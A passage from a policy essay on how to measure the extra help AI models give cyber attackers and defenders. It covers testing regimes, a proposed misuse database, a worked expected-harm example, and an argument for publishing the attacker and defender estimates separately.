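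Because trials are slow, a workable rule might require automated tests for each release and periodic trials to check whether those tests still predict how people perform. Regulators would also have to decide how much detail companies should publish, since a report showing which model helps most with which step could be useful to attackers.

RAND also proposes a widely accessible database that tracks how AI misuse relates to malicious cyber activity. It could provide evidence about how many people attack and how often, which trials can't, but it would have the same gaps as the incident records it drew on.

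### Counting help to defenders

Tests of attackers don't measure how much a model helps defenders. The same model that helps a novice exploit a flaw can help the software's owner find and fix it first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protection before advanced attack capabilities spread. On this view, holding a model back also hurts defenders, who lose time they could have spent fixing flaws.

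The expected-harm sum can account for defenders, since better defence lowers attackers' chance of success. In the invented example, AI raised the success rate from 1% to 5% and doubled the number of attackers, which increased the expected harm from $100,000 to $1 million. If defenders used AI to block half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the expected harm would fall to $500,000. They would have to block 90% to bring it back to $100,000.

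A test that measures only offence can exaggerate the harm a model adds, because defenders benefit from the model too. But that doesn't show that they benefit enough to offset the help it gives attackers. Measuring the benefit would take trials in which defenders work with and without AI, ideally against attackers who also have it. OpenAI sells models to defenders, which gives it a reason to emphasise defenders' gains.

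A total can also hide who gains and who loses. A bank with a security team may be much safer with AI, while a small firm that never installs updates faces more attackers and gets no benefit. Defenders who find flaws quickly still have to repair them without breaking anything, and agents did this badly in the CyberChainBench tests.

Companies already weigh benefits to some extent. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires regular reports explaining whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. But if a company subtracts the gains to defenders before publishing an uplift figure, readers can't tell a harmless model from one that greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Publishing the two estimates separately would let a government protect the people who lose out, for instance by paying for security fixes at small organisations before a model's release.
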